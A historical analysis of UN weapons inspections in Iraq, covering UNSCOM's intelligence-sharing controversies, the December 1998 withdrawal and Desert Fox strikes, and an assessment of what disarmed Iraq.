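In 1996 UNSCOM began to gather intelligence itself. It wanted to know how Iraq moved hidden items out of the inspectors' way. Ritter proposed listening to the radio traffic of the security services that moved them, and Ekéus approved. According to a *Washington Post* report of 8 January 1999 (reproduced in full in Klevnas, *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*), inspectors carried commercial radio scanners into Iraq and sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding.

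The intercepts included warnings that inspectors were coming and orders to hide things. The decoded text arrived too late for the inspectors to act on it, but they learned something from it about how the concealment worked. Time reports that the British grew tired of going through thousands of hours of recorded conversation, 99 per cent of it worthless.

UNSCOM also had trouble getting the results back. In a memo he gave the director of the CIA in September 1996, Ekéus complained that although UNSCOM had run three of these missions since January, it had been "denied access to the data" (quoted in Gellman 1999, *Washington Post*).

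In March 1998 the United States took over the operation and replaced the scanners with automatic equipment that sent the signals straight to its own analysts. American officials said this was safer for the inspectors, because Iraq might have caught them with the scanners. Ritter told the *Boston Globe* that the Americans had pressed Britain and Israel to withdraw and had "bullied their way in" (Lynch 1999, *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*). Both accounts may be true, since the new system protected the inspectors and also gave Washington sole control of the information.

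Washington now let only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, see the results. This excluded Ritter, who had started the work. The FBI was investigating whether Ritter had improperly given classified information to Israel, and he maintained that the US government had approved everything he did there. He resigned in August 1998.

Ritter claimed that the Americans were "not feeding any of it back" to UNSCOM. American officials replied that they had cut off Ritter, not UNSCOM, and said they had passed on everything relevant. Ritter could not easily tell which account was true, because he would have received nothing either way. But UNSCOM could not check whether it had received everything relevant, because only the American officials saw all of the intercepts. At one point UNSCOM's staff were so suspicious that American officials invited them to inspect the raw material.

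### The disclosures of January 1999

Gellman's article broke the story on 6 January 1999, three weeks after the inspectors had left Iraq. Its sources, people close to Kofi Annan, said he had convincing evidence that UNSCOM had helped the United States penetrate Saddam Hussein's security apparatus. Annan's spokesman denied it the same day, saying "We have only rumours" (United Nations, *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM*, 1999).

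According to sources cited in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999), Annan's advisers wanted to replace Butler, whom Russia and China detested, which gave them a motive for leaking the story. By 8 January American officials had confirmed the eavesdropping themselves, so the motive mattered less. The officials said they had given UNSCOM whatever concerned weapons and had kept other material, some of which might help to destabilise the Iraqi government. They called this material a by-product of the search and said it had proved to be of little value.

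Butler told reporters that UNSCOM had "never conducted spying for anybody", and called it "completely false" that he had handed an intelligence operation to the Americans. This is hard to reconcile with what the American officials said. He later told Scoblic that UNSCOM had used less help from foreign intelligence in 1998 than in the two years before. That may be true, but it does not address the complaint that UNSCOM had lost control of the operation that continued.

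The evidence for the various allegations differs a great deal in quality.

| Allegation | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM intercepted Iraqi security communications with foreign help | US officials; Ekéus's memo of 1996 | Admitted and documented |
| The United States ran the operation from March 1998 and kept some of the results | US officials | Admitted |
| The United States secretly eavesdropped on the Iraqi army through UNSCOM's cameras | Unnamed US officials; classified documents seen by a reporter | Probable, never officially confirmed |
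| The CIA used an inspection in June 1996 to support a coup | Ritter | One witness, with no direct evidence |
| The intercepts helped to select bombing targets in December 1998 | Unnamed officials | Plausible, but disputed |

### The hidden channel

Gellman (1999) reported on 2 March an operation that UNSCOM had never approved. Since March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM had been sending pictures from its monitoring cameras to Baghdad by radio. According to Gellman, the American technicians who built the system were intelligence operatives, and they had hidden equipment in it that picked up communications between Iraqi commanders and their troops. An inspector told him that UNSCOM had no use for these communications.

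American officials told Gellman they had considered the danger of discrediting international arms control but thought discovery unlikely. They had wanted a source that did not depend on "a multinational body that might or might not continue to operate". They therefore told neither Ekéus nor Butler. Gellman's sources said the CIA did inform Duelfer. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls.

Ekéus did not believe the story because, he said, Iraqi technicians took the relay stations apart all the time and would have noticed anything that did not belong. The objection is reasonable, but the people who hid the equipment presumably expected such checks. The change in the American government's public statements also gives the report some support. In January a senior official had said that the United States "didn't put people on U.N. teams" as its agents. In March the CIA, the Pentagon, the White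 House and the State Department all declined to repeat any categorical denial. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* quotes the White House spokesman insisting that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, but he would not say whether UNSCOM had known.

Ritter's account is consistent with Gellman's but does not confirm it. He told Frontline that he had once come across activity in Iraq that looked like American intelligence work under UNSCOM's name, and that he thought Ekéus did not know about it. He took his suspicions to Duelfer, who advised him to stop looking into them. Ritter then put them in a memo to Duelfer and did not pursue them further. He acknowledged that he might have been entirely wrong.

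If the report was accurate, the hidden channel was a more serious abuse than the joint eavesdropping, which at least began as a search for weapons. The hidden channel had nothing to do with weapons, and it exploited the monitoring cameras, which Iraq had agreed to.

### A coup and a list of targets

Ritter's most serious charge concerns June 1996, when a team tried to inspect Special Republican Guard sites. He says that nine of the team's members came from the CIA's covert action branch, and that the CIA was then backing a plot against Saddam Hussein that relied on units of the same Guard. An Iraqi told him that the United States was using the inspectors to support the coup.

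Ritter concedes he has no direct evidence of a link. UNSCOM had its own reason to inspect the Guard, which it believed was moving hidden items, so the timing may have been a coincidence. But Iraq had little reason to assume this, since it had penetrated the plot months earlier, according to Ritter.

Butler disputed Ritter's reliability in general. He said Ritter based part of his account of American interference on a meeting with Madeleine Albright in Bahrain that never took place. He also accused Ritter of first blaming American weakness towards Iraq for what had gone wrong, then blaming infiltration by the CIA. Ritter's two explanations are compatible, however, since a government can block inspections it finds inconvenient and still exploit the others.

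More than one source has claimed that the eavesdropping helped to select bombing targets. During the American and British strikes of December 1998, bombs and missiles hit the home of Abed Hamid Mahmoud, Saddam Hussein's secretary, and the headquarters of organisations that UNSCOM had been investigating, including the Special Security Organization. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, relayed an American daily's report that US and UN officials said some of the targets had come from data collected by the eavesdropping. Lynch, writing in the *Boston Globe*, thought this was still unclear. Butler strongly doubted it because the Pentagon had plenty of other sources of information.

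The overlap between the two lists proves little, because any government that wanted to weaken Saddam Hussein would have targeted the services that protected him. The admissions in Time are stronger evidence, because they came from officials who would have preferred to deny the charge. The officials conceded that the intercepts could provide details on possible targets, and one said the information was useful but had helped "only moderately". These admissions show that the American military could have had such information from UNSCOM's operation, but not which targets, if any, it chose because of it.

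Vest and Madsen (1999) noted that newspapers disagreed about which American agencies had taken part and what they had done. Much of the reporting relied on unnamed officials, and no public inquiry ever tested the competing accounts.

### Where inspection ends and spying begins

American officials disagreed about whether UNSCOM had been spying. A White House aide told Time that "the whole purpose of UNSCOM was to spy on Iraq". The Pentagon's spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, called it "a disarmament agency, not a spy agency" in an exchange printed in Mother Jones' *Clinton's Other War* (1999). When a reporter asked where he drew the line between spying and gathering information, he said he saw no need to draw one.

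Ritter thought that methods people associate with espionage were lawful inspection as long as the people using them worked only for UNSCOM and its chairman was in charge. Who controls the work is a better test than which technique is used, because a U-2 takes the same photograph whoever asks for it. By Ritter's test, the eavesdropping of 1996 is doubtful, because UNSCOM recorded the signals but foreign agencies decided what UNSCOM got back. The operation the Americans ran from March 1998 fails the test, and so does the hidden channel.

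Even an operation that passed that test could have threatened the Iraqi government, because its security services used the same coded frequencies to guard Saddam Hussein and to move hidden items. Ritter said his team would "dump" anything it heard about the president's safety, but the agencies that decoded the tapes had made no such promise. Ekéus says he warned members of the Security Council about this problem in early 1997.

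Without help from governments, UNSCOM would have had to rely on what Iraq chose to declare, and it would have missed much of the nuclear and biological programmes. But that help gave Iraq reasonable grounds to see some inspectors as agents of a country that wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government. American spying makes Iraq's resistance after 1996, including its attempt to expel the American staff in 1997, easier to understand. It cannot explain why Iraq's deception began, because the eavesdropping started years later.

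The dilemma was less severe than it looks, because the most valuable intelligence was not the most compromising. The satellite tracking of 1991 and the sales records of 1995 exposed whole programmes, and in both cases governments gave the useful information to UNSCOM. The intercepts gave foreign governments far more than they gave the inspectors, and led to no hidden arsenal. In fairness to Ekéus, nobody could have known in 1996 that there was probably no arsenal left to find.

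The United States played down the wider damage. James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, would not confirm any espionage, but he argued that UNSCOM was a unique case and set no precedent for other arms control agreements, which states join voluntarily. Butler did fear wider damage. Gellman quotes him as saying in private that if the reports were true, "Rolf Ekeus and I have been played for suckers", and that such spying helped only those who reject serious arms control. Arms Control Today wrote that the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility.

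The accusations continued after UNSCOM ended. In July 2002 Ekéus himself told Swedish radio that the United States and other countries had manipulated the inspections and sought information on Saddam Hussein's whereabouts, according to BBC News' *Iraq arms teams were 'manipulated'* (2002). Talks on letting inspectors back into Iraq were failing at the time. Within weeks Iraq's foreign minister sent the interview to the UN as evidence of espionage, in a letter printed in Scoop's *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq* (2002).

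### Could safeguards have worked?

A UN panel that reviewed the inspections in March 1999 proposed that the UN employ inspectors directly wherever possible instead of borrowing them, and that monitoring serve only the purposes of the Council's resolutions (Arms Control Association, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*).

If the Commission had employed inspectors directly, they would no longer have depended on their governments for pay, but they might still not have put the Commission first. When Ritter suspected a secret American operation, he did not tell Ekéus, who was in charge of the inspections. He explained to Frontline that he was "American, above all else". The second remedy was already an UNSCOM rule. Butler said that he always insisted on it, but that he could not know what others did behind his back.

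A stricter safeguard is for governments to give the inspectors intelligence and get nothing in return. This could have worked for trade records and defectors' reports, which governments already had. It would have worked less well for the U-2, because the Americans flew the aircraft and handled the film. They would have learned where UNSCOM was looking just from a request for pictures of a particular building.

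With the intercepts, information could not flow only from governments to UNSCOM, because whoever decoded them also read them. To avoid this, UNSCOM would have needed its own codebreakers, but the only people with the skill worked for governments. The realistic alternative was to give up eavesdropping altogether. The inspectors would have lost some knowledge of how Iraq hid things, but they would not have missed any weapons that anyone has since identified.

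If Gellman's sources were right, the Americans who ran the hidden channel never asked for permission, so no rule about sharing would have stopped them. UNSCOM's best protection would have been equipment built and checked by technicians from several countries. Some of its technical staff noticed unexplained transmissions that coincided with the U-2's flights, but could not find their source.

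## Why did the inspectors leave in December 1998?

Richard Butler ordered the inspectors out of Iraq on the night of 15 December 1998, after an American warning, and the United States and Britain began bombing the next day. Iraq did not expel the inspectors, but it had cut off their work twice in the previous five months, and after the bombing it refused to let them return.

### From August to November

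Iraq opened its presidential sites to inspectors in the spring of 1998, and by the summer it was complaining that it had gained nothing in return. According to evidence quoted by the Iraq Inquiry (2016), the Security Council came close that July to agreeing that Iraq was no longer pursuing nuclear weapons, but the United States blocked the decision. Iraq protested on 30 July and said it would judge UNSCOM's attitude by its next meeting with Butler.

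At that meeting, on 3 August, Butler refused to declare Iraq disarmed. Two days later Iraq stopped all disarmament inspections but said monitoring could continue. It demanded an end to the oil embargo and a reorganized UNSCOM, with its head office in Geneva or Vienna instead of New York. Under Iraq's plan, the five permanent members of the Security Council would have equal numbers on a new governing board and take turns chairing it, and Iraq would attend as an observer.

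Iraq restricted monitoring too, by keeping inspectors away from sites they had not visited before. Duelfer, Butler's deputy, called the remaining monitoring "virtually useless" in Sutterlin (2000), *Interview with Charles Duelfer*. He believed, from confidential conversations, that Iraq had decided that August to give up on satisfying the Council and let the sanctions wear away.

Kofi Annan proposed a "comprehensive review" of what Iraq had and had not done. The United States objected that this was bargaining with Saddam Hussein, but Britain and others saw some value in it. In Resolution 1194, on 9 September, the Council offered to hold the review once Iraq resumed full cooperation.

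On 30 October the Council set out its first ideas about how the review would work. The next day Iraq ended all cooperation with UNSCOM, including monitoring. Tariq Aziz later complained, in a letter that UNSCOM summarised, that the Council had not made clear how the review would lead to the end of the oil embargo. Iraq would hardly have cared about this if it had already given up on the Council, so it had probably not made up its mind in August as firmly as Duelfer thought.

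On 4 November Butler told the Council that he could no longer give it any assurance about Iraq's weapons. The next day all fifteen members voted for Resolution 1205, which condemned Iraq's decision as a "flagrant violation" and demanded that Iraq reverse it. American and British forces gathered in the Gulf, and on 11 November Butler moved his entire staff to Bahrain.

Annan appealed to Saddam Hussein twice in writing. On 14 November, with an attack imminent, Aziz replied that Iraq would work with the inspectors again, and Iraq's ambassador sent further letters confirming that there were no conditions. President Clinton called off the strikes but kept the forces in the Gulf, and the inspectors returned on 17 November. As Portugal's ambassador later recalled, the United States and Britain warned that month that they would act without returning to the Council if Iraq failed to cooperate fully.

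### Four weeks of inspections

The Council had said it would judge Iraq by its "unconditional and sustained cooperation", and Butler tested that cooperation across all of UNSCOM's work. The body of his 15 December report, reprinted as Butler (1998), *The Iraq Crisis*, is more mixed than its conclusion.

| Type of work | What Iraq allowed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for documents | One of the 12 sets that UNSCOM asked for in November | Iraq withheld the rest, along with the Air Force document and several biological papers |
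| Monitoring of known sites | Most inspections | Iraq withheld missile test data, put conditions on photographs of bombs and closed one site on a Friday |
| Visits to undeclared sites that might hold dual-use equipment | Entry to all but one | An Iranian opposition group occupied the exception, and Iraq said it had no authority there |
| Searches for banned items | Entry to five of six sites | Iraq blocked one site and had prepared at least two others before the inspectors arrived |

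The most serious failure concerned documents. Iraq handed over 64 pages about a missile unit, which did not seem to contain what UNSCOM wanted, and said that the other papers did not exist, could not be found or were irrelevant. Some may really have been lost, but Iraq certainly had the Air Force document that it had taken back from the inspectors in July. It kept this document in a sealed envelope and offered only to "consider" the relevant parts with UNSCOM's experts, with Annan's envoy present.

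Iraq also began to dispute the finding of VX traces on its missile warheads. It claimed that somebody had tampered with the samples sent to the United States, although three groups of international experts had found the test results valid.

Other items on Butler's list were minor or old, such as the law against weapons work that Iraq had owed the UN since 1991.

Butler correctly concluded that Iraq had not given the full cooperation it had promised. He slightly overstated the case when he added that Iraq's conduct had "ensured that no progress was able to be made" on disarmament. UNSCOM recorded the following April that inspectors had confronted Iraq in early December with evidence of an undeclared import of growth medium, and Iraq had then admitted the import and revised its figures. Another team, which was still in Iraq when Butler sent his report, established part of what had happened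 to a shipment of yeast extract. These gains were small, and the biological account was still unusable, but UNSCOM had made them within a month of returning.

### The party headquarters

On 9 December a team arrived without notice at a Baghdad building that Iraq identified as a headquarters of the ruling Ba'ath Party. Butler wrote that UNSCOM had "solid evidence" of banned material there, but he did not describe it. Iraqi officials called the site sensitive. Butler believed the improved rules of December 1997 had replaced those of 1996, and he had told his chief inspector to insist on whatever access he needed. The officials then asked for a formal letter saying what the inspectors were looking for. The inspectors left after long discussions.

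Iraq gave a similar account. *Iraq bars UN team from party offices* (Usborne, 1998) reports that the Iraqi official who liaised with the inspectors said they had withdrawn after failing to produce a list of what they expected to find, and accused them of manufacturing a crisis. Lakhdar Brahimi, a senior aide to Annan, said that unannounced inspections had been going well but that this one was "a bit provocative".

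Iraq had promised unrestricted access, so it broke that promise by asking for a letter. The letter would also have told the officials exactly what to remove. But Butler wrote only that the talks had failed to produce "satisfactory access", so Iraq may have offered entry on terms he thought inadequate.

According to a later account, Saddam Hussein was in the building that day. Butler's report does not mention him, nor do the press reports by Usborne and by IPS, *Iraq Again Obstructs UN Arms Inspectors* (1998), so the claim is uncertain. If he was there, concern for his safety would explain the refusal, and the incident would provide almost no evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons.

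### The IAEA's report and Annan's letter

The IAEA reported on 14 December that Iraq had provided "the necessary level of cooperation" for its work. Since 17 November the agency had carried out 28 inspections at known sites and, jointly with UNSCOM, 11 at new ones. It had also made 113 visits to collect environmental samples and interviewed three people who had held key posts in the secret nuclear programme.

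The two reports are compatible. The IAEA reported that Iraq had let it complete a list of activities, and Butler acknowledged that most of UNSCOM's monitoring had gone ahead too. But Butler also needed documents that would settle the missile, chemical and biological accounts. The IAEA had only a few questions left about the past, so it depended much less on documents that Iraq might refuse to hand over.

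Annan (1998), in *Letter dated 15 December 1998 from the Secretary-General*, sent both reports to the Council that evening. He described UNSCOM's as "a mixed picture" and pointed out that it included material from before 17 November. He suggested three options without recommending any of them:

- The Council could decide that the past month gave it too little basis for a comprehensive review.
- It could find that Iraq had not cooperated fully but give it more time to do so.
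- It could go ahead with the review, because it was important to know exactly what disarmament had achieved since 1991.

None of these options involved force, and the bombing began before the Council could choose between them.

### The withdrawal

That night Peter Burleigh, the acting American ambassador to the UN, telephoned Annan to say that the United States was asking its own personnel to leave Iraq and that Butler had been advised to withdraw UNSCOM's staff. The United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing of Office of Spokesman for Secretary-General* (1998) records that Butler ordered his staff out and informed Annan rather than consulting him. The IAEA, which depended on UNSCOM's logistics, also moved its people to Bahrain. But 142 international staff from the UN's humanitarian operations stayed in Baghdad and gathered in the UN offices at the Canal Hotel.

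Iraq's ambassador, Nizar Hamdoon, accused Butler of removing the inspectors without the Council's knowledge or approval, to clear the way for the attack. Butler had told the Council's president that evening, but the Council had not approved the withdrawal. He said he had acted to protect his staff, which was a good reason because the inspectors were unarmed and could have become casualties or hostages. But their withdrawal also removed a practical obstacle to the bombing.

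### Operation Desert Fox

The American and British strikes, called Operation Desert Fox, lasted from 16 to 19 December. On the first day, the Council broke off a public debate to discuss Iraq in private, and the strikes began before the Council had finished considering the reports. Britain said the aims were to reduce Iraq's ability to build and use banned weapons and to reduce the military threat Iraq posed to its neighbours.

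The targets included security headquarters as well as military and weapons-related sites. On 21 December the American commander, General Anthony Zinni, showed reporters a photograph of bomb damage to the Ba'ath Party's headquarters in Baghdad, reproduced in *Operation DESERT FOX* (Pike, 1998). The headquarters may have been the building that the inspectors tried to enter on 9 December.

A British assessment quoted by the Iraq Inquiry claimed that the strikes had destroyed key buildings of the Directorate of General Security and "set back" Iraq's ability to revive its chemical and biological programmes, but Duelfer called the bombing "rather feckless". He said Iraq had had weeks of warning, had moved valuable equipment from buildings into the open, and could rebuild walls cheaply. Both may have been right about the buildings. But with the inspectors gone, nobody could go in and check what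 had happened to the equipment.

RFE/RL reported that after the strikes Iraq renounced all cooperation with UNSCOM, and Russia and China called for Butler's replacement. UNSCOM never worked in Iraq again. The Council replaced it with UNMOVIC a year later, but UN weapons searches did not resume until November 2002.

### Did Butler write the report to fit the strikes?

On the night the bombing began, Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, told the Council that Butler had "grossly abused his authority" and distorted the situation in Iraq. China's ambassador called the report evasive and said its purpose might have been to provide a basis for the attack. The United Nations' *Iraq Contends International Law Flouted; United States, United Kingdom Say Diplomacy Exhausted* (1998) summarises both speeches.

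They had some grounds for suspicion. Butler visited the American mission to the UN four times on 14 December, the day before he finished the report. The Irish Times' *Butler denies his UN report on Iraq served US war aims* reported that American officials acknowledged knowing his wording in advance and trying to influence it "at the margins". Another Irish Times report cited sources who said that American officials had played a direct role in shaping the text.

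The timing was also convenient. Diplomats thought the United States could hardly attack once Ramadan began later that week. President Clinton was also facing impeachment over the Monica Lewinsky affair. Duelfer believed this had affected the decision to bomb, though he acknowledged that the people who made the decision would deny it.

Butler insisted that his report "danced to no one's tune" and that UNSCOM's experts had supplied the evidence. On 17 December he also denied timing it to suit the United States (Aita, 1998, *Richard Butler Says His Report Was Honest, Factual*).

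The evidence supports Butler's main finding. Hamdoon did not deny the incidents. He objected that Butler had picked five from about 300 operations, and that in one of them Iraq had only asked UNSCOM to respect the Muslim day of prayer. This is a fair reply to a charge of general obstruction, but the number of operations does not show how little Iraq had done to answer the requests for documents. Butler had complained publicly about the missing documents on 7 December, a week before his visits to the American mission. Sweden, Slovenia and Portugal, which took no part in the bombing, also told the Council that Iraq had broken its promise.

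Washington had not always wanted confrontation either. In August, Gellman (1998) reported in *U.S. Fought Surprise Inspections* that the Clinton administration had secretly tried for months to dissuade UNSCOM from conducting surprise inspections, because it wanted to avoid a crisis. This makes it harder to believe that Washington planned every provocative inspection, but it also shows that the administration expected to influence when inspectors tested Iraq.

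American influence could have affected the emphasis of Butler's report more easily than its facts. He gave one sentence to the monitoring inspections that had gone well and ended by saying that UNSCOM could not do its disarmament work. Another chairman might have reported the same incidents and stressed what UNSCOM had been able to do.

Even as written, the report did not require anyone to bomb Iraq. Annan read it and offered three peaceful options, while Tony Blair, the British prime minister, called it "damning", according to the Iraq Inquiry. The United States and Britain already had forces in place and had said they would act without a new vote, but they still needed a public justification. A few days earlier, Usborne had seen little enthusiasm for strikes even in Washington unless Butler declared that Iraq was blatantly impeding him. Most likely, Butler's finding was accurate and the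 two governments used it to justify an attack they had already prepared. But Butler had spent so much of the previous day at the American mission that the finding looked like the Americans' own.

### Withdrawn, not expelled

Butler ordered the inspectors out in December 1998 in anticipation of an attack, but many people later believed that Saddam Hussein had expelled them. FAIR, an American media watchdog, complained in 2000 that the *Washington Post* had repeatedly printed this mistake, although the newspaper had reported the evacuation correctly when it happened. The confusion is understandable, because Iraq had expelled the American inspectors in November 1997.

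The inspectors left because the bombing was coming, but the mistake makes the bombing look like a response to their departure. Iraq was still admitting them to most sites in mid-December, and its allies expected a review of sanctions within weeks, yet the mistake also suggests that Iraq was desperate to get rid of them, perhaps because they were close to finding something. The United States and Britain chose to attack knowing that they might lose the inspections, including the monitoring that was mostly working.

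Iraq was still responsible for keeping the inspectors out afterwards. Butler had also withdrawn everyone in November, and they were back at work within a week because Iraq agreed to receive them. When he withdrew them again in December, Iraq refused to let them return.

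## What did the inspections achieve?

The inspections eliminated most of the banned weapons Iraq still had after the 1991 war. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of dozens of missiles, tens of thousands of chemical munitions and Iraq's main plant for biological weapons. The Americans who searched the country after 2003 found no stockpile and no revived chemical, biological or nuclear programme. But UNSCOM never certified that Iraq had disarmed. In January 1999 it wrote that it had "no confidence" that Iraq had destroyed all its biological agents.

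### Who destroyed what

The table compares what UNSCOM saw destroyed with what Iraq said it had lost in the 1991 war and what it said it had destroyed in secret.

| Item | UNSCOM supervised | Iraq attributed to the war | Iraq said it did alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported long-range missiles | 48 | 0 | 85 |
| Combat mobile launchers | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Filled chemical and biological munitions | 21,825 | 5,498 | 854 |
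| Empty munitions for such agents | 18,223 | 36,500 | 28,808 |
| Bulk chemical agent (tonnes) | 411 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Key ingredients for chemical agents (tonnes) | 2,610 | 823 | 242 |

The last two columns are Iraqi claims. UNSCOM accepted about 34,000 of the munitions that Iraq said were destroyed in the war and about 13,660 of those it said it had destroyed on its own. *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999) counts more than 88,000 chemical munitions, compared with UNSCOM's 40,048. The higher total probably includes the claims that UNSCOM accepted, since adding them to 40,048 gives nearly 88,000.

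If Iraq's account is right, the 1991 bombing destroyed no long-range missiles or combat mobile launchers. The evidence for this is fairly good. The foreign supplier confirmed how many launchers it had sold, and in 1997 UNSCOM identified wreckage from all ten imported combat launchers. It had witnessed the destruction of five of them. For the four combat launchers that Iraq had built, UNSCOM relied mostly on Iraqi documents.

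Bombs did far more damage to the chemical arsenal, but 36,500 of the 41,998 munitions Iraq said it had lost to them were empty rockets. Inspectors supervised the destruction of less than a third of the munitions Iraq had in January 1991, but these included about three quarters of the filled ones. They also had Iraq destroy about 600 pieces of equipment for making chemical weapons.

The biological programme lasted longest. While Iraq denied that it existed, it kept the programme's equipment, supplies and staff together and retained the fermentation plant at Al Hakam. Inspectors did not supervise the plant's destruction until May and June 1996, five years after the inspections began, according to the United Nations' *UNSCOM* chronology. Amorim reports that about 60 pieces of equipment from three other sites and 22 tonnes of growth medium from four more were also destroyed.

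The nuclear work went faster. The IAEA had finished most of the destruction by the end of 1992, and in February 1994 it removed the last material that Iraq could have used in a bomb.

### Watching the factories

Iraq kept many of the factories that had worked on its weapons. UNSCOM's list of places involved in making banned missiles has 25 entries, some of them for different projects at the same complex. The inspectors had buildings destroyed at only two of these places, although the war had already wrecked several others. They put 23 of the 25 under monitoring, and Iraq had abandoned the remaining two.

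UNSCOM made similar choices about machines and chemicals. It identified more than a hundred machines from Iraq's project to build missile engines. It ordered Iraq to destroy five, tagged eleven and banned them from missile work, and released the rest because Iraq had plenty like them elsewhere. It also released about 200 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride, which can be used to make the nerve agent sarin, for civilian use. About 140 tonnes of it were still under monitoring in January 1999.

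Monitoring began with a baseline survey of the dual-use sites, machines and materials that Iraq had to declare. Inspectors tagged important equipment so that later teams could tell whether Iraq had moved it. Cameras and air samplers ran at some sites between visits. Inspectors based in Baghdad also made unannounced visits, took samples, checked documents and used aerial photographs.

In March 1996 the Security Council added a check on trade by approving the export/import mechanism in Resolution 1051. Iraq and its suppliers' governments both had to report sales of listed dual-use goods, so inspectors could compare the reports and look for the goods in Iraq. Amorim notes that the lists covered more than those of the chemical weapons treaty and the main export control arrangements.

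UNSCOM designed its monitoring on the assumption that Iraq would first disclose everything and give up its banned items. It therefore searched for hidden weapons separately, which made the monitoring less intrusive. But Iraq never made a full disclosure, so the monitors compared what they saw with a partly false baseline.

Iraq had already shown that it could hide banned work inside permitted work. In about August 1991 it began a secret missile project called J-1 at sites where it was openly developing a short-range missile. Staff hid or removed J-1 parts before inspectors arrived. Iraq made the first of six test flights in early 1993, about when UNSCOM sent its first monitoring team to Iraq's missile designers. Iraq disclosed the project only in late 1995. It said the missile had flown no further than 134 kilometres, but UNSCOM calculated that it could exceed the 150-kilometre limit. UNSCOM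 had no permanent cameras at the missile test stands in early 1993, so J-1 mainly shows the limits of occasional visits.

### The gyroscopes

The gyroscopes that Jordan intercepted in November 1995 are a better test of monitoring, because the system was running by then. Ekéus told Middle East Quarterly that gyroscopes were a "bottleneck" for Iraq in building missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres.

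In November 1993, the month Iraq accepted monitoring, it set up working groups to study the gyroscopes used in its Scuds. Iraqi officials said that an engineer had supplied a set of three he had kept at home as a "souvenir", and that the work stopped after two weeks. UNSCOM could not verify either claim.

That year an Iraqi missile plant also ordered guidance parts through a foreign middleman. Iraq said its officials discovered what he had sent, had the shipment removed from the country in May 1994 and warned the missile plants not to deal with him again. Three months later two major plants signed new contracts with him. One plant's director included a "secret list" of technology worth several million dollars.

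The middleman got some of the parts into Iraq in July 1995. In early November, Israel tipped off UNSCOM about the deal, and Jordanian customs officers seized another shipment at the port of Aqaba. In December, after initial denials, Iraq said the middleman had bought the gyroscopes by mistake.

The parts came from dismantled Russian submarine missiles. The Washington Institute thought Iraq wanted them for a planned missile with a range of 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres. Early reports put the shipment at 115 gyroscopes, but a Russian research group found that more than 800 had left Moscow for Iraq that year, according to Jamestown Foundation's *More Russian Gyroscopes Sent to Iraq?*.

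Monitoring did not expose the contracts or the July delivery. Cameras and tags could show what Iraq did with a machine in a factory, but not what a director had agreed with a smuggler. The export/import mechanism, which the Council approved four months after the seizure, would not have stopped this deal, because neither side would have reported it. The mechanism was more useful for dual-use goods. In 1994, Iraq imported a large vacuum furnace without telling UNSCOM. Under the new rules, the failure to report it would have been a violation, and inspectors would not have had to prove what the furnace was for.

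But Iraq was still a long way from having a new missile. It also needed engines, and UNSCOM had cameras at the stands where Iraq would have had to test them. Monitoring missed the purchase but might well have caught the later stages of development.

### The Amorim panel

By January 1999, the inspectors had left and the Security Council was divided. That month it asked Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador, to lead a review. His panel of 20 included UNSCOM and IAEA staff as well as Russian and Chinese diplomats. In March the panel reported that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes has been eliminated", although important questions remained.

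American, Russian and Chinese members all accepted this sentence, which matters because their governments agreed on little else about Iraq. But the panel did no inspecting and relied on briefings from UNSCOM and the IAEA, existing reports and some Iraqi papers. In remarks published by the United Nations (1999), Amorim told the Council that the panel had no mandate to make a political assessment of Iraq's compliance, so its finding did not give Iraq the certification it wanted.

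The panel mentioned a possible "point of impasse" in the search for answers about old weapons, with each year of work producing less. It proposed making the search part of a tougher monitoring system, which would assume that Iraq still knew how to build banned weapons and might obtain the materials. There would be more inspectors and regular visits to military sites. Monitoring would be more intrusive the more questions Iraq left open.

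This plan was sensible because inspectors were much more likely to spot a new weapons plant than to work out what had happened to melted rockets. It would also have let Iraq get lighter inspections by answering questions. But the panel did not say when sanctions would end, which Iraq cared about most.

The proposal also came too late. IPS's *Disarmament Report Gives Push to Monitoring Work* (1999) points out that Iraq had itself asked for a move to monitoring only months before. After the December bombing and the spying disclosures, Iraq opposed all UN disarmament work. The Acronym Institute concluded that the bombing, which was meant to help UNSCOM complete its inspections, had apparently ended them.

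### What the Iraq Survey Group found

Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's former deputy chairman, led the Iraq Survey Group when it reported in 2004. Unlike UNSCOM, the group could question captured officials and read the fallen government's files.

The group found no stockpiles, only a small number of chemical munitions from before 1991. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It found no direct evidence of plans for a new biological weapons programme after the destruction of Al Hakam in 1996. However, Iraq had continued to develop some missiles that could fly further than the UN allowed.

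The group also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, but it found no written plan. Its evidence about his intentions came largely from interviews with prisoners, who had reasons to say what their American captors wanted to hear. That makes it less reliable than the evidence about weapons stocks, but it is still a reason to think that Iraq would have needed monitoring for a long time, even after giving up every weapon.

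### What disarmed Iraq?

Bombing in 1991 destroyed many chemical munitions and much of the industry, but inspectors still had to deal with the missiles, the bulk chemical agent and Al Hakam.

Iraq destroyed most of the missiles itself, but the inspectors deserve some of the credit, because Iraq gave up its plan to keep them after the inspectors caught it moving nuclear equipment. If the inspectors had been easier to fool, Iraq might have kept the missiles for years.

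Sanctions made new weapons harder to build by limiting imports and reducing Iraq's income, but they could not destroy existing ones. In *Disarming Iraq*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, Phillips (2002) put the lost oil income at more than $120 billion and took this sum as a measure of how much Saddam valued his weapons. If the Iraq Survey Group was right, Iraq lost most of that money when it had few or no such weapons left.

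From 1998 to 2002, no UN inspectors were searching for weapons in Iraq, yet Iraq did not revive its chemical, biological or nuclear programmes. The presence of inspectors cannot explain this, so sanctions, fear of another attack and Iraq's own choices must have mattered more. But the earlier inspections helped, because Iraq would have had to replace the plants and materials it had lost, including the Al Hakam plant.

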